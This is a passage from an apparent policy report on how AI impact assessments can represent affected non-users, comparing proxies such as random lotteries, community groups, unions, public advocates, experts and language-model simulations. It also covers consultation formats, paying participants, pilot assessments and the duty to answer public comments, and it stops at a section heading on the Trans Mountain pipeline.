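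The people who would live in the new block have the most to gain from it, but they are not at the meeting. Many live in another town, and none of them knows yet that they will live in the block. Often only the developer speaks in favour, and the board has good reason to discount the view of someone who will profit.

Affected non-users are in much the same position, because they have no connection with the project when the decision is made. If the navigation company from the earlier example held an open meeting about its shortcut, many residents of the shortcut would come. Residents of the main road would have less reason to, because they might get a quieter street, but the gain would be small and uncertain. The company might be the only one to mention them, and people would discount that too. An open invitation can therefore miss the people a system helps as well as those it harms. Unlike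 future residents, though, the main road's residents already have addresses, so it is possible to write to them.

Martin and Venugopal (2026) found a similar pattern in California in a much larger study, *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*. They transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 cities and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. Speakers were about four and a half years older than other registered voters, and 62% of them were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46% of other voters. Only slightly more speakers owned homes (74% compared with 70%), which is a reason not to rely heavily on the 85 people from Arlington, although councils discuss many things besides housing. Both studies compare speakers with registered voters, so the comparison group excludes children and non-citizens, who can't register.

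Making meetings easier to attend has not made the people who speak at them representative. When California cities stopped letting people speak by phone or video, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change, apart from some sign of a shift in age. In the Massachusetts towns, people who spoke at online meetings were again older, whiter and more likely to own their homes than other voters.

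### Drawing names at random

A lottery stops the most motivated people from choosing themselves. The assessor picks people at random from a list, such as all the addresses in a town, and invites them to study the question and give a view. In 2004, British Columbia asked an assembly of ordinary citizens, chosen largely by lot, to design a new voting system. The political theorist Mark Warren calls such people citizen representatives, because they act for other citizens as well as for themselves.

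A small draw can easily miss a small group. If the group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that one randomly chosen person is not a member is 1 − p. The chance that n people include no members at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member, the assessor must bring this down to 0.05:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

To be fairly sure of including at least one member of a group, an assessor needs a sample of 59 people if the group makes up 5% of the population, 149 if it makes up 2%, and 299 if it makes up 1%. If 200 of a town's 40,000 residents live on the shortcut, they are 0.5% of the population, and the assessor would need 598 people.

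These figures assume that everyone on the list is equally likely to accept. If members of the 5% group accept half as often as other people, perhaps because they work nights or distrust the police, the number needed rises from 59 to 116. If the list leaves a group out, no number is large enough, so a draw from Canadian addresses cannot include the mother in Lagos.

Even when the draw includes someone from the affected group, one member is not enough to represent it. The only resident of a shortcut street in a large assembly may like the new traffic because she runs a café, and the assembly can't tell whether her neighbours agree. She may also not realise that the question concerns her street. Her neighbours did not choose her and can't replace her, and the other members can outvote her. Drawing more members from the group would help show whether her view is shared, since they could disagree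 with each other. To have a 95% chance of including at least three people from a group that makes up 5% of the population, the assembly needs 124 members.

A cheaper option is for the assessor to reserve seats, drawing most of the assembly from the whole town and a few members from the shortcut alone. This works only for groups the assessor has already identified, so a lottery can't make up for a careless search. A lottery is best suited to questions that affect nearly everyone a little, such as whether a city should have face-scanning cameras at all.

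### Organisations, public bodies and experts

An assessor who needs detailed knowledge of one group will usually turn to an organisation. The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Outreach Plan*, a worksheet for bodies assessing an AI system, suggests choosing at least three groups of affected people and then looking for organisations that already represent them. It describes the ideal partner as one that deals directly with the people it speaks for, employs full-time staff and does some policy work. Preferring organisations with full-time staff is practical, since somebody has to read the documents, but it passes over the groups with the least money. The worksheet adds that volunteer-led groups can also be valuable partners. A harder problem is that many affected non-users, such as people who once walked past a camera, have no organisation to represent them.

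The worksheet also relies on the idea that meeting the needs of the people most at risk helps everyone. Its example is the sloping kerb, which cities built for wheelchair users but which also helps people with pushchairs. This idea is a good reason to start with vulnerable groups, but it doesn't hold when interests conflict. Every car that the navigation app keeps off the shortcut stays on the main road, so a residents' association from one street can't speak for residents of the other.

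Organisations can also misrepresent the people they speak for. Kernell and Veiberg suggest asking whether an organisation has regular contact with enough people of enough different kinds. An LGBTI organisation whose members are nearly all young gay men, for instance, can't report on the experience of the whole community. Where several organisations speak for one group, the assessor should hear more than one. Family members and carers can also misrepresent the person they care for, because they may see harm in a product that person values.

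Unions do well on authorisation and accountability, since members normally elect their leaders and can vote them out. Kernell and Veiberg treat independent unions as workers' legitimate representatives, but also want assessors to talk to workers themselves. However, unions answer to their members, whose interests may differ from those of other affected people. A bus drivers' union knows exactly how long a bus waits in the navigation app's new queue, but it may not argue for the later last bus that passengers want if drivers don't want it.

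A public body or appointed advocate can speak for people who will never organise. Many US states have an official who represents household customers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner to speak for people not yet born. The commissioner can review public bodies' work and make recommendations, but can't block a decision. Such offices are permanent and have staff, and some can demand documents. The people they speak for usually can't dismiss them, but courts, funders and parliaments can keep them in check. The main danger is that the government that appoints the advocate may also run the system being assessed. A single national equality body also can't study every council's software and would have to choose its cases.

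Experts can establish things that affected people can't easily find out themselves. A resident knows that the turbines keep her awake, but a specialist has to work out what they do to her lungs. Academics may also have earned the trust of people who wouldn't talk to an official. Kernell and Veiberg advise checking how long the academics have worked with the group and how rigorous their methods are, since a single short project is weak evidence for general claims. Even a very good expert can only report what a group has experienced or is likely to suffer, and its members must decide for themselves whether they would accept the noise in return for lower local taxes.

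Some people are safer if an outsider speaks for them. Salkin gives the risk of exposure as one reason to accept a representative who does not belong to the group. A person without immigration papers who passes police cameras on the way to work should not have to identify herself to the police to object to the cameras. A lawyer or charity can describe the problem without naming anyone.

Who picks the proxy also matters. *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights*, by Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, warns that organisations may carry out assessments in bad faith to justify what they already do, and says that policy must settle who represents the public. A rule naming certain bodies in advance, as the European Parliament proposed for the AI Act, would make it harder for a deployer to choose a representative likely to agree with it.

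### Language models playing the absent

The cheapest proxy is a language model told to answer as a resident, a tenant or a claimant's child would. Researchers already use models this way. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used a model to rate how severe and plausible various AI harms were, because asking lay people about every scenario would have cost too much. The study tuned the model on 234 scenarios that people had rated, and lay people gave their own judgements in a separate part of the method.

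How well such answers match real people's depends on the measure. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", models that each imitate one real person. Each twin received its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, on subjects from personality to spending. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

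| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale still scores 0.83. Even random answers therefore score fairly well. Correlation is more informative because it measures whether twins give higher answers for people who gave higher answers, with 1 being a perfect match. The twins were somewhat better at estimating group averages, but their typical error was still about as large as the error from asking ten real people, which an assessor could do instead.

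Two earlier studies were more encouraging, finding that twins matched people's answers about 85% and 88% as well as the people matched their own when asked again. Peng and colleagues reply that the second study did not compare its twins with simpler personas, and that both used well-known questions that the models may have seen in training. The newer test also makes the method look better than it would be for non-users, because it had 500 answers from each person. An assessor doesn't have those answers from residents of the shortcut, and probably doesn't even have their demographic details.

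*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with personality questionnaires. Many models had low average errors because they stayed close to typical answers. GPT-4 did best, but it is several generations old, and newer models may do better. Still, a proxy that describes the average person is least useful for people in unusual situations, such as the one family on the street with a child on a ventilator.

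Spangher and colleagues ran the test closest to a real consultation, prompting models to suggest how a proposed federal rule should change. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched points made by real commenters. The feedback was general, with fewer citations than people's comments and little of their personal experience. For most models, it agreed most with comments from government bodies, overlapping with up to 68% of their claims, and least with comments from unions, overlapping with as little as 26%. Prompting a model to take on a persona did not remove the skew. Models that lean towards the government's view are a poor choice to represent people affected by a government's own system.

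These results compare models with people who chose to comment, who differ from those who didn't. A model could in theory be closer to the silent residents of the main road than the speakers at the meeting are. But the assessor could only find out by asking those residents, which would make the model unnecessary.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a government that owes a community a consultation can't meet that duty by using a model to predict what the community would say, even if the prediction were perfect, because people have political standing as well as opinions. The paper says models can still help anticipate objections and identify groups that a proposal would burden unequally, much as developers already use them to draft lists of stakeholders.

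### Four tests for a proxy

An assessor can compare these options by asking who chose the proxy, whom it answers to, what it cannot know, and how the people it speaks for can reject it as their representative.

| Proxy | Who chose it? | Whom does it answer to? | What can't it know? | How can people disown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who answer an open invitation | They chose themselves | Nobody | What those who stayed away think | By commenting too, if they hear of it in time |
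| Randomly selected residents | A lottery | Nobody, though they can explain their reasons | The experience of groups the draw missed | By objecting to the published report |
| Community organisation | Usually the assessor, from those that exist | Its members, board and funders | The lives of people it has no contact with | By leaving it or backing another group |
| Union | Its members | Its members | How the system affects people outside the workplace | Members can vote out its leaders; others can only object |
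| Public body or advocate | A government or parliament | Parliament, courts and funders | Daily details, unless it goes and asks | By complaining to whoever oversees it |
| Expert | Usually the assessor | An employer and other experts | Which trade-offs people would accept | By publicly disputing the evidence |
| Language model | The assessor, who also writes its instructions | Nobody | Local facts that nobody has recorded | They can't, unless the assessor publishes its answers |

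No proxy in the table does well on all four questions, so it makes sense to combine proxies with different weaknesses. For the police cameras, a randomly selected assembly could consider whether the city should have them, a migrants' charity could speak for people who are afraid to attend, and an equality body could check whether the force had left anyone out. The third question is worth putting to each proxy directly. An organisation that readily names the people it can't speak for is probably more reliable about the rest, and the assessor can use its answer to decide whom to look for next.

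Organisations tend to neglect the fourth question, although dealing with it takes little effort. An assessor should publish who spoke for whom and what they said where the people concerned will see it, such as on the sign beneath a camera or on the visa application page. The notice should include an address where anyone can write to say that the proxy doesn't speak for them. A single letter shouldn't disqualify a proxy, because its writer may be no more typical than the café owner. If twenty letters arrive from the same street, the assessor should go there and ask for someone else. If none arrive, the assessor should check that people saw the notice.

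## Running the consultation

An assessor who knows whom to consult and when still has to make practical decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting or ask for letters, what to tell people beforehand, and whether to pay them. Many organisations never make these decisions because they don't consult anyone.

### What organisations do now

The best recent evidence comes from data protection. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries, including lawyers, consultants and data protection officers. Of the 21 who discussed whether they involve data subjects, eleven said they rarely or never do, and five said they do. Some mentioned surveys, questionnaires or focus groups. Six consult an employee council, which can speak for staff but has no special knowledge of passers-by or customers' families.

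One interviewee had never involved data subjects because clients saw no reason to. Another said they were hard to involve, and a third pointed out that the law doesn't require it for every project. Interviewees also mentioned confidentiality and the expense of consulting when an industry may have millions of data subjects. An American consultant thought people "do not want to be bothered".

Consultation doesn't require surveying everyone affected, so it can be less expensive than feared. An assessor needs hundreds of answers to measure how common a view is, but far fewer to find out what the problems are. Barnett and Diakopoulos found that each extra online reviewer added fewer new topics than the last. Similarly, a dozen residents of one street could probably name most of the problems that the whole street would.

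Wairimu and colleagues found their 26 interviewees through their own professional contacts and those people's contacts, and 19 worked in Europe, so the figures don't show what share of organisations consult. The interviewers also asked about other stakeholders, but the study gives no separate figure for people who are not in the data at all, such as a claimant's children, whom organisations probably consult even less often.

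For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden who develop, use or study AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. The many measures they mentioned for reducing risks included "stakeholder consultations", with no detail about who took part. One provider said that customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights to prompt internal guidelines.

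FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public, including six parents of school-age children, about software that assesses how well children read. The child is the decision subject here, so the parents are affected non-users. Only one of the six knew that such software existed, but the parents still raised specific concerns, such as that it might misjudge a child who stutters or speaks a regional dialect. One deployer had already noticed a similar problem with children who speak another language at home, so the parents weren't the only source of this information. But the exercise suggests that people can comment usefully on a system they hadn't heard of before if somebody explains it to them.

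### Informing people or sharing power

"Consultation" can refer to anything from a leaflet to a negotiation. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks these practices on eight levels by how much power people have over the result. Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, was writing about federal programmes to rebuild poor city districts, where officials often claimed a community's support without giving it any influence. The table applies the ladder to a police force that wants facial recognition cameras.

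| Rung | What the police force does |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | It puts a few residents on a committee so that it can claim local support |
| 2. Therapy | It holds sessions to cure people of their worries instead of discussing the cameras |
| 3. Informing | It puts up signs and delivers leaflets |
| 4. Consultation | It runs a survey or a hearing but promises nothing about the result |
| 5. Placation | It gives residents two of the ten seats on the board that approves camera sites |
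| 6. Partnership | It agrees the rules with a residents' body, and neither side can change them alone |
| 7. Delegated power | It gives residents most of the seats on the board, or a veto over sites |
| 8. Citizen control | It leaves a residents' body to decide on the cameras and manage the budget |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. On rungs three to five, the force can listen to every objection and still do what it had planned. None of the AI rules compared earlier in this report goes beyond the fourth rung. Mantelero criticises both the GDPR and the AI Act for paying too little attention to participation.

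The ladder is a good defence against token consultation because it prompts organisers to consider what would happen if people said no. It is also courteous to tell people in the invitation which rung is on offer. A resident who gives up two evenings expecting a partnership, then learns that the force only wanted comments, will be harder to recruit next time.

Critics of Arnstein's ladder doubt that giving participants more power is always better. Tritter and McCallum (2006), writing about health care in *The Snakes and Ladders of User Involvement*, object that the ladder measures only power. It leaves out how well a process is run and what different people know, and by its standard, involvement has failed when a patient wants to contribute without taking charge. Collins and Ison (2009) argue in *Jumping off Arnstein's Ladder* that with problems such as adapting to climate change, nobody yet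 knows the problem or the answer. They think people should work this out together, and that a contest over who decides may prevent them from doing so.

Consultation is also difficult because affected non-users often have conflicting interests. If residents of the shortcut controlled the navigation app from the earlier example, they would presumably send the cars back to the main road, leaving its residents powerless instead. Arnstein recognised that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a uniform group, and listed objections to community control, including its cost and the risk that new leaders would exploit their neighbours as the old ones had. For a routing app, a partnership on a narrow question seems more sensible than control by one street. For instance, representatives of both streets could agree with the company on the hours when the app may use the shortcut.

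### Evidence from environmental decisions

Whether giving people more influence improves decisions is partly an empirical question, and environmental researchers have studied it for decades. Their main method is the case survey, in which they collect written accounts of many decisions and score each account on the same list of features so they can compare the cases.

In *Democracy in Practice* (2002), Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford scored 239 American cases of public participation from a thirty-year period on about a hundred features of their setting, process and results. They measured success by progress towards five goals: bringing public values into the decision, improving its quality, resolving conflict, building trust and informing the public. How an agency ran the process mattered more than the setting, such as how badly the parties got on beforehand. Cases tended to go well when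 the agency was responsive, the participants were motivated and had some control, and the discussion was good. Intensive formats, such as negotiations, did better than public hearings.

However, intensive groups sometimes reached agreement by leaving out awkward people or subjects, and they did little to inform the wider public. A small group that meets ten times may work very well for its members while residents of the next street know nothing about it. Affected non-users could therefore be served worse by a successful group of this kind than by a mediocre hearing that anyone can attend.

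The method also has a selection problem, because the survey can include only cases that somebody wrote up, and people tend to write up the striking ones. The scores for process and result also usually come from the same account. An author who was pleased with the outcome may have described the meetings favorably, which would make good process look more effective than it was.

In 2008 a US National Research Council panel reviewed a broader range of evidence in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*. It compared case studies, surveys of many cases, experiments on group discussion and practitioners' experience, rather than coding a new set of cases, and looked for conclusions that several kinds of evidence supported. The panel concluded that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions when done well but can do more harm than good when done badly.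 It recommended adequate funding and staff, a clear purpose, openness about the process, and a commitment from the agency to use what it hears. It found no single best format and advised agencies to work out what is likely to go wrong in their own situation and adjust as they go.

The panel reviewed a reassuring range of evidence, but that evidence included Beierle and Cayford's cases, so it isn't fully independent of the earlier study. Few of the studies had a comparison group, and few continued long enough after a decision to show what happened to the river or forest involved.

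The largest and most recent of the three reviews, *Does Stakeholder Participation Improve Environmental Governance?* (Jens Newig and colleagues, 2023), analysed 305 public environmental decisions in 22 Western democracies. Several coders independently scored each case on numerical scales, which reduces the effect of one reader's judgement. The researchers then used statistical models to relate features of the process to how much environmental protection each decision called for. Decisions tended to call for more protection when participants had more power over them, and this was among the most consistent findings. More intensive communication also helped.

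This partly supports Arnstein, since power appears to matter as well as good conversation. But Newig and colleagues also depended on cases that scholars had chosen to study, and an agency that already wants strong protection may be more willing to share power with people who agree. The outcome they measured is narrow too, because a plan can protect a wetland well and still treat the people who fish there badly.

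None of the three reviews covers software, but they do cover the same basic situation, in which an organisation that knows more than the public consults outsiders about a project it wants to carry out. It seems reasonable to conclude that, for AI too, the organisation's responsiveness matters more than the type of meeting, and that an assessor who picks a small, intensive format needs another way to reach the people outside it.

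### Choosing a format

Written comment is the cheapest format. It gives people time to think and lets someone who fears exposure write through a lawyer or charity. It also suits precise corrections, such as fixing a wrong bus route on a map. But it favours people who write easily in the official language, and nobody can ask the writer what a sentence means.

At a public hearing, people speak in turn, often for two or three minutes each, and officials mostly listen. A hearing puts objections on the record in front of witnesses, which makes them harder to lose. But it is a poor way to get answers, because a resident who asks how many cars will come may get no reply before the next speaker begins. The people who speak may also differ a lot from those who don't, as the housing meetings in Massachusetts showed.

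In a workshop, a facilitator takes a small group through a task. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, 2025) describes workshops in which citizens of six countries considered generative AI and facial processing technology. Participants explored the consequences, mapped the stakeholders, assessed the risks and worked out measures to address them. This format suits affected non-users because they don't need to arrive with an opinion. It can also correct the assessor's list. If ten residents mark up a street map, for example, one of them will probably include a crossing that the assessor missed.

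A deliberative panel takes longer but examines the issues in more depth. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, convened the Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which 50 members of the public heard evidence and discussed technologies such as facial recognition over several months. They called for stronger legislation, independent oversight and minimum standards. The members included affected non-users, since anyone who walks down a street can be scanned. The institute also held separate workshops with groups that the technology might affect more, including disabled people and people from ethnic minorities. The Council considered biometrics in general, so it could not judge whether a specific use, such as a camera outside a particular clinic, was appropriate.

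Finally, affected people can run the assessment themselves. In 2018 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, published *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, an investigation of the police department's predictive tools based on public records, surveys and focus groups. Many residents of the districts the tools picked out had never dealt with the systems, and they helped to set the questions as well as answer them. The department dropped one tool in 2019 and another in 2020. The coalition can't take all the credit, because an official audit had criticised the programmes and the police chief cited budget pressure for the second decision. Like the department, a group that sets out to end a programme is also unlikely to look hard for evidence against its position.

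Most assessments need no more than two of these formats. For the navigation app, a workshop with residents of both streets and an address for written comments would be enough. A national police programme could justify a deliberative panel, followed by local workshops near the proposed sites.

A council with forty AI systems can't hold a workshop for each, and residents wouldn't attend them all. Staff also tire of repeated assessments. One professional interviewed by Wairimu and colleagues complained of "assessment fatigue" and described the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as "just one more thing to do". A council can reduce fatigue among residents and staff by holding one session for both the FRIA and the data protection assessment, and by asking a standing panel about several minor systems in one evening. It should keep separate sessions for systems that heavily affect a particular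 group.

### Information people can use

In FRA's study, one deployer of a reading-assessment system said that some parents might not have received or understood the information about it. Another mentioned a letter assuring parents that the AI's analyses were "completely objective". The letter was easy to read, but it gave parents no reason to ask about dialects, which FRA's other interviews suggest was worth asking about.

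A plain-language explanation has to include the likely harms and whatever is still uncertain or undecided. A company could tell residents that its update "improves network efficiency through dynamic load balancing", or that about 200 more cars an hour may use their street on weekday mornings, that it isn't sure how many will pass the school at opening time, and that it hasn't yet decided on the hours. The second version is easier to understand and easier to object to, which may be why organisations often write the first. Before sending out a leaflet, an assessor can ask five people from the affected group to read it and explain it back, and redraft it if they can't.

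A leaflet is not enough to explain a complicated system. Open Future's *Friction and AI Governance* includes a facilitator's account of "scaffolding", a teaching method used in a citizens' assembly. The facilitator breaks the subject into activities that become gradually harder, and participants can ask questions, experiment and make mistakes. In a workshop on police cameras, people might first compare pairs of photographs and guess which show the same person. They could then see how the software scores the same pairs, which would help them understand what a threshold is before they discuss how high a score should be for an officer to stop someone. The drawback is time, which Open Future acknowledges can be difficult to manage when participants have very different experiences.

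Whoever writes the briefing influences the answers, even if they mean well. A police force, for example, will naturally describe the arrests first. It could invite a critic, such as a civil liberties group, to write one page of the briefing and check the rest for omissions.

### Access to the system and trade secrets

Some questions require participants to examine the system themselves rather than rely on a briefing. Di Campli San Vito (2025) describes a British project on "participatory AI auditing", run by seven universities with 25 partner organisations, in which people without a background in AI examine predictive and generative systems, alone or in groups. The paper lists domain experts, regulators, decision subjects and end-users as participants. It does not list affected non-users, although nothing in the method would exclude them.

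Affected non-users may need a different kind of access from end-users, who want to know whether the system gives good answers. Someone living on a street that a navigation app uses as a shortcut wants to know when the app will send cars past her house, so a test account that shows her one driver's route won't help much. She needs a simulation of the whole neighbourhood at rush hour, preferably one that lets her change the rules and see where the traffic goes instead. Similarly, passers-by learn little from a facial recognition camera's software, but could learn a lot from the criteria for the watchlist and the number of false alerts at each setting.

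Companies object that such access would reveal trade secrets. This objection is reasonable when someone asks for source code or for details that would help people evade a security system, and one of the privacy professionals feared that publishing too much would help attackers. But most of what non-users want to know concerns the system's effects, such as the number of extra cars on a street. That number is hardly a trade secret, since residents will be able to count the cars themselves.

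If information really is sensitive, an independent adviser can read it under a confidentiality agreement and report the conclusions. This is second best, since residents have to trust a summary, but it works better if they choose the adviser. Deployers may also lack the information themselves. Another of the professionals said that vendors often keep their own assessments vague on purpose. A public body's contract should therefore require the vendor to share test results with consulted groups.

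### Pay and independent advice

When a vendor's engineer, a council's lawyer and a resident attend the same workshop, usually only the resident is unpaid. Munarini (2025) reflects on a series of workshops about equity in AI for non-experts. The workshops had no institutional support or financial incentives and were not part of a larger event, and attendance was low at first. One organiser's experience can't show which of these factors kept people away, but an unpaid session costs a cleaner who gives up a shift more than it costs a retired solicitor.

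Paying participants costs less than organisations tend to fear. If twelve residents attend two three-hour sessions at £20 an hour, their pay comes to £1,440. Three days of an independent adviser's time at £600 a day adds £1,800, and a room, an interpreter and childcare might add £1,000. The total is £4,240, about 2% of a £200,000 software contract. A small parish using a free chatbot shouldn't spend that much, and a letter and an hour-long session in the library may be enough.

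Paying participants may bias them in the organiser's favour. The organiser can reduce this risk by promising a flat fee in advance, paying it whatever people say, and having another body hand it out. The organiser should also check whether the payment would reduce anyone's welfare benefits, especially when the consultation is about a benefits system.

An expert adviser may help residents more than the fee does. Without one, they can't explain what is wrong with a traffic forecast they dislike. The best-known attempt to correct this imbalance in expertise took place in northern Canada.

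In 1974 the Canadian government appointed Thomas Berger, a judge, to examine a proposed pipeline along the Mackenzie Valley that would have carried Arctic gas to customers in southern Canada and the United States. About 30,000 people lived in the region, roughly half of them Indigenous, and many hunted, trapped and fished on the land the pipeline would cross. They would bear the pipeline's effects without buying the gas, much like affected non-users of an AI system.

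Berger ran two kinds of hearing. At formal hearings in Yellowknife, about 300 experts gave evidence and faced cross-examination. He also travelled to 35 communities, where nearly 1,000 people spoke, about one in thirty of the region's residents. These speakers could use their own languages, and lawyers didn't cross-examine them. The national broadcaster reported on the hearings in English and in Indigenous languages, so people in one settlement could hear what those in another had said. Berger required the participants, including the companies and the government, to disclose which studies they held, so that others could ask to see them.

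The inquiry cost about 5.3 million Canadian dollars. Roughly 1.8 million of that went to Indigenous organisations, environmental groups and others to hire staff, lawyers and experts. To qualify, a group had to have an interest that deserved separate representation, show a record of concern about it, lack enough money of its own, and present a plan for spending the grant. It also had to account for the spending afterwards. These conditions address the common fear that funding will attract people who only want the money. The pipeline would have cost billions, so the inquiry cost a small fraction of 1% as much.

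In 1977 Berger recommended that no pipeline ever cross the northern Yukon, and that the government wait ten years before building one in the Mackenzie Valley, to allow time to settle Indigenous land claims. Funded groups had provided much of the evidence on how people used the land. The inquiry shows that people scattered over a region the size of western Europe can take part in a technical argument if someone pays for advisers and goes to meet them. It doesn't establish that the funding produced the recommendation, since Berger was an unusually attentive judge with an unusually broad mandate, and people remember the inquiry partly because it was exceptional.

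Funding has since become more common in Canada, where federal law requires a programme to help the public take part in impact assessments of major projects. From 1989 to 1996, Ontario went further by letting panels order a project's backers to pay objectors' costs in advance, but the province then let the law lapse. None of the AI rules compared earlier provides money for participants. A fund would be simple to add, perhaps financed by a small levy on large public contracts for high-risk systems. A body other than the deployer should decide who receives the money.

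### Trials with AI systems

AI researchers have begun to test consultation as part of impact assessments. The trials so far are small, and most focus on people close to the system.

In *Proposing PaFRIA*, Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues (2026) set out a participatory version of the FRIA, developed in part at the Technical University of Munich. Their version follows the requirements of Article 27 and adds the stakeholder involvement that Recital 96 only suggests. They revised the process repeatedly with deployers, experts and "affected end-users", identified six groups of tensions along the way, and turned these into principles for designing such an assessment.

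Deployers helped to shape the process, which is encouraging because a method that only researchers can use would have little future. But the three groups that took part did not include non-users. An "affected end-user" might be a caseworker whose job the system changes, or an applicant who types into it. Neither can be expected to know what happens to the applicant's family. Anyone who adopts PaFRIA could fix this by adding a fourth group, chosen by following the system's effects outwards as described earlier. They could also test whether the same six tensions then appear, since people with no connection to a deployer may want quite different things from it.

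Data & Society opened its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in 2023 to pilot assessments with affected communities. Recruitment under the lab's outreach worksheet goes through existing organisations, so non-users can take part if they already have an organisation, such as a tenants' union in their building. Others would depend on a broader civil liberties or neighbourhood group to notice the problem.

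The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment: A Case Study in Healthcare* (2022) describes a seven-step process that the institute worked on with England's National Health Service. The process was for companies and researchers who wanted access to a planned national collection of medical images, such as chest X-rays, to develop AI.

1. The applicant's team completes an exercise about the possible benefits and harms of its project.
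2. The health service checks the application and filters out unsuitable ones.
3. The team presents the project at a workshop, where patients and members of the public discuss what could go wrong or right.
4. The team revises its assessment to include what it heard.
5. A data access committee reads the assessment and decides whether the team gets the images.
6. The health service publishes the assessment.
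7. The team repeats the exercise as the project changes.

The fifth step gives this design an advantage over an ordinary FRIA. An outside committee can refuse to give the applicant the images it wants, so the applicant has a practical reason to take the workshop seriously. The health service organises the workshop, which stops the applicant from inviting only people who already support it. Participants advise in front of the committee, but they are still on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder because the committee makes the decision.

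The design gives non-users a partial role. Patients whom a tool will help diagnose are decision subjects, but patients whose old scans train it may never encounter it, and members of the public may include people who care for a sick relative. A carer might point out that a faster diagnosis is of little use if the treatment is eighty miles away and there is no bus. But the process reserves no places for carers, so whether anyone raises this depends on who is on the panel. The 2022 report describes a process for a trial and contains much less evidence about whether workshops changed what developers built.

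Even a well-designed process may fail in ordinary use. CECU compared experience with a Dutch and a Catalan assessment model. Pilots with guided sessions and expert facilitators showed the value of a reflective, participatory approach. With less supervision, organisations tended to treat assessments as bureaucratic exercises and relied on closed questionnaires with little critical thought. FRA adds that some government bodies in a Dutch pilot lacked the expertise to carry out the process.

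A pilot with a skilled facilitator mostly tests what the method can do at its best. A small council would learn more from a trial in which an ordinary official runs the workshop from a ten-page guide, with a modest budget and no help from researchers. An observer could record which affected non-users came, whether they understood the system, and which of their concerns reached the written assessment. Until someone tries that, the environmental advice about money and staff is probably the safest to follow. A facilitator who has run fifty difficult public meetings is likely to be a better investment than a more elaborate form.

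## Weighing and answering what people said, and checking afterwards

None of the AI rules compared earlier requires the assessor to reply to the people consulted. American environmental law required such replies for decades, and Canadian judges have examined closely what a real reply involves.

### The duty to respond

Under the 1978 NEPA regulations, an agency had to consider the comments on its draft "both individually and collectively" and respond to them in the final statement. The text of the rule, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Response to comments* (2007), gave agencies five possible responses:

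1. change the project or one of the alternatives
2. develop and evaluate an alternative that the agency had not seriously considered
3. improve the analysis
4. correct a factual error
5. explain why the comment needs no further response, citing sources, authorities or reasons

An agency that chose the fifth response also had to say, where appropriate, what would make it reconsider. It was supposed to attach all substantive comments to the final statement, including those it did not discuss, or summaries if there were very many. Under the guidance, an agency did not have to explain its whole methodology again to someone who merely called it inadequate, but it had to answer a specific criticism, even a brief one.

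This duty to answer suits affected non-users because it doesn't depend on how many people raise a point. If a single resident points out that a map omits her well, the agency owes her an answer, even if a thousand people wrote in support of the project. She doesn't get a veto, since the agency can answer by explaining why it disagrees.

The duty to answer comments has weakened. Under a later version of the rule, reproduced on FindLaw, an agency "may respond" but need not answer each comment. The Council on Environmental Quality has since withdrawn its regulations, so practice now varies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own rule, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), still lists the same five responses. According to JD Supra's *Department of Interior Overhauls NEPA Regulations*, the Department of the Interior's handbook requires its agencies to invite comment only when they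 announce a full impact statement, not for shorter environmental assessments, though they may ask for more. An agency that doesn't invite comments on its findings will have few criticisms of them to answer.

The best argument for a weaker duty to reply is the volume of comments. Mehta and colleagues found 59,000 comments for one project in 2020, and nobody can write that many separate replies. Grouping identical letters solves most of this problem, but grouping letters by topic can leave some concerns unanswered. Suppose forty residents write to a navigation company about noise, and one parent writes that the diverted cars will arrive just as the school opens. If the company files all 41 letters under "traffic concerns" and replies about noise, it has ignored the parent. It should group two comments only if the same reply would answer both.

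### What a usable record holds

The record should let a reader trace each point from the person who made it to the decision. Part of the record for the navigation app's shortcut might look like this:

| Point made | Reply | Change, or reason for none |
|---|---|---|
| Cars will reach the school crossing as lessons begin (a parent) | The school's timetable confirms this | The company will consider keeping the app off the street during the school run |
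| The bus will get stuck in the new queue (a passenger) | The operator expects a delay of under a minute | No change. The company will reconsider if the delay passes two minutes |
| Don't release the update at all (a resident) | The company compared the update with no update | See the comparison of alternatives |

If a proxy made the point, the record should name the proxy and the people the proxy spoke for. "We have noted your concern" doesn't belong in the middle column, because it would fit any comment.

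The third row works only if the company has studied the option of doing nothing. The 1978 regulations required agencies to compare each project with "no action", and to name the environmentally preferable alternative in the final decision even if they chose another. Without that comparison, an assessor can answer people who want smaller changes but not people who don't want the system.

### The Trans Mountain pipeline

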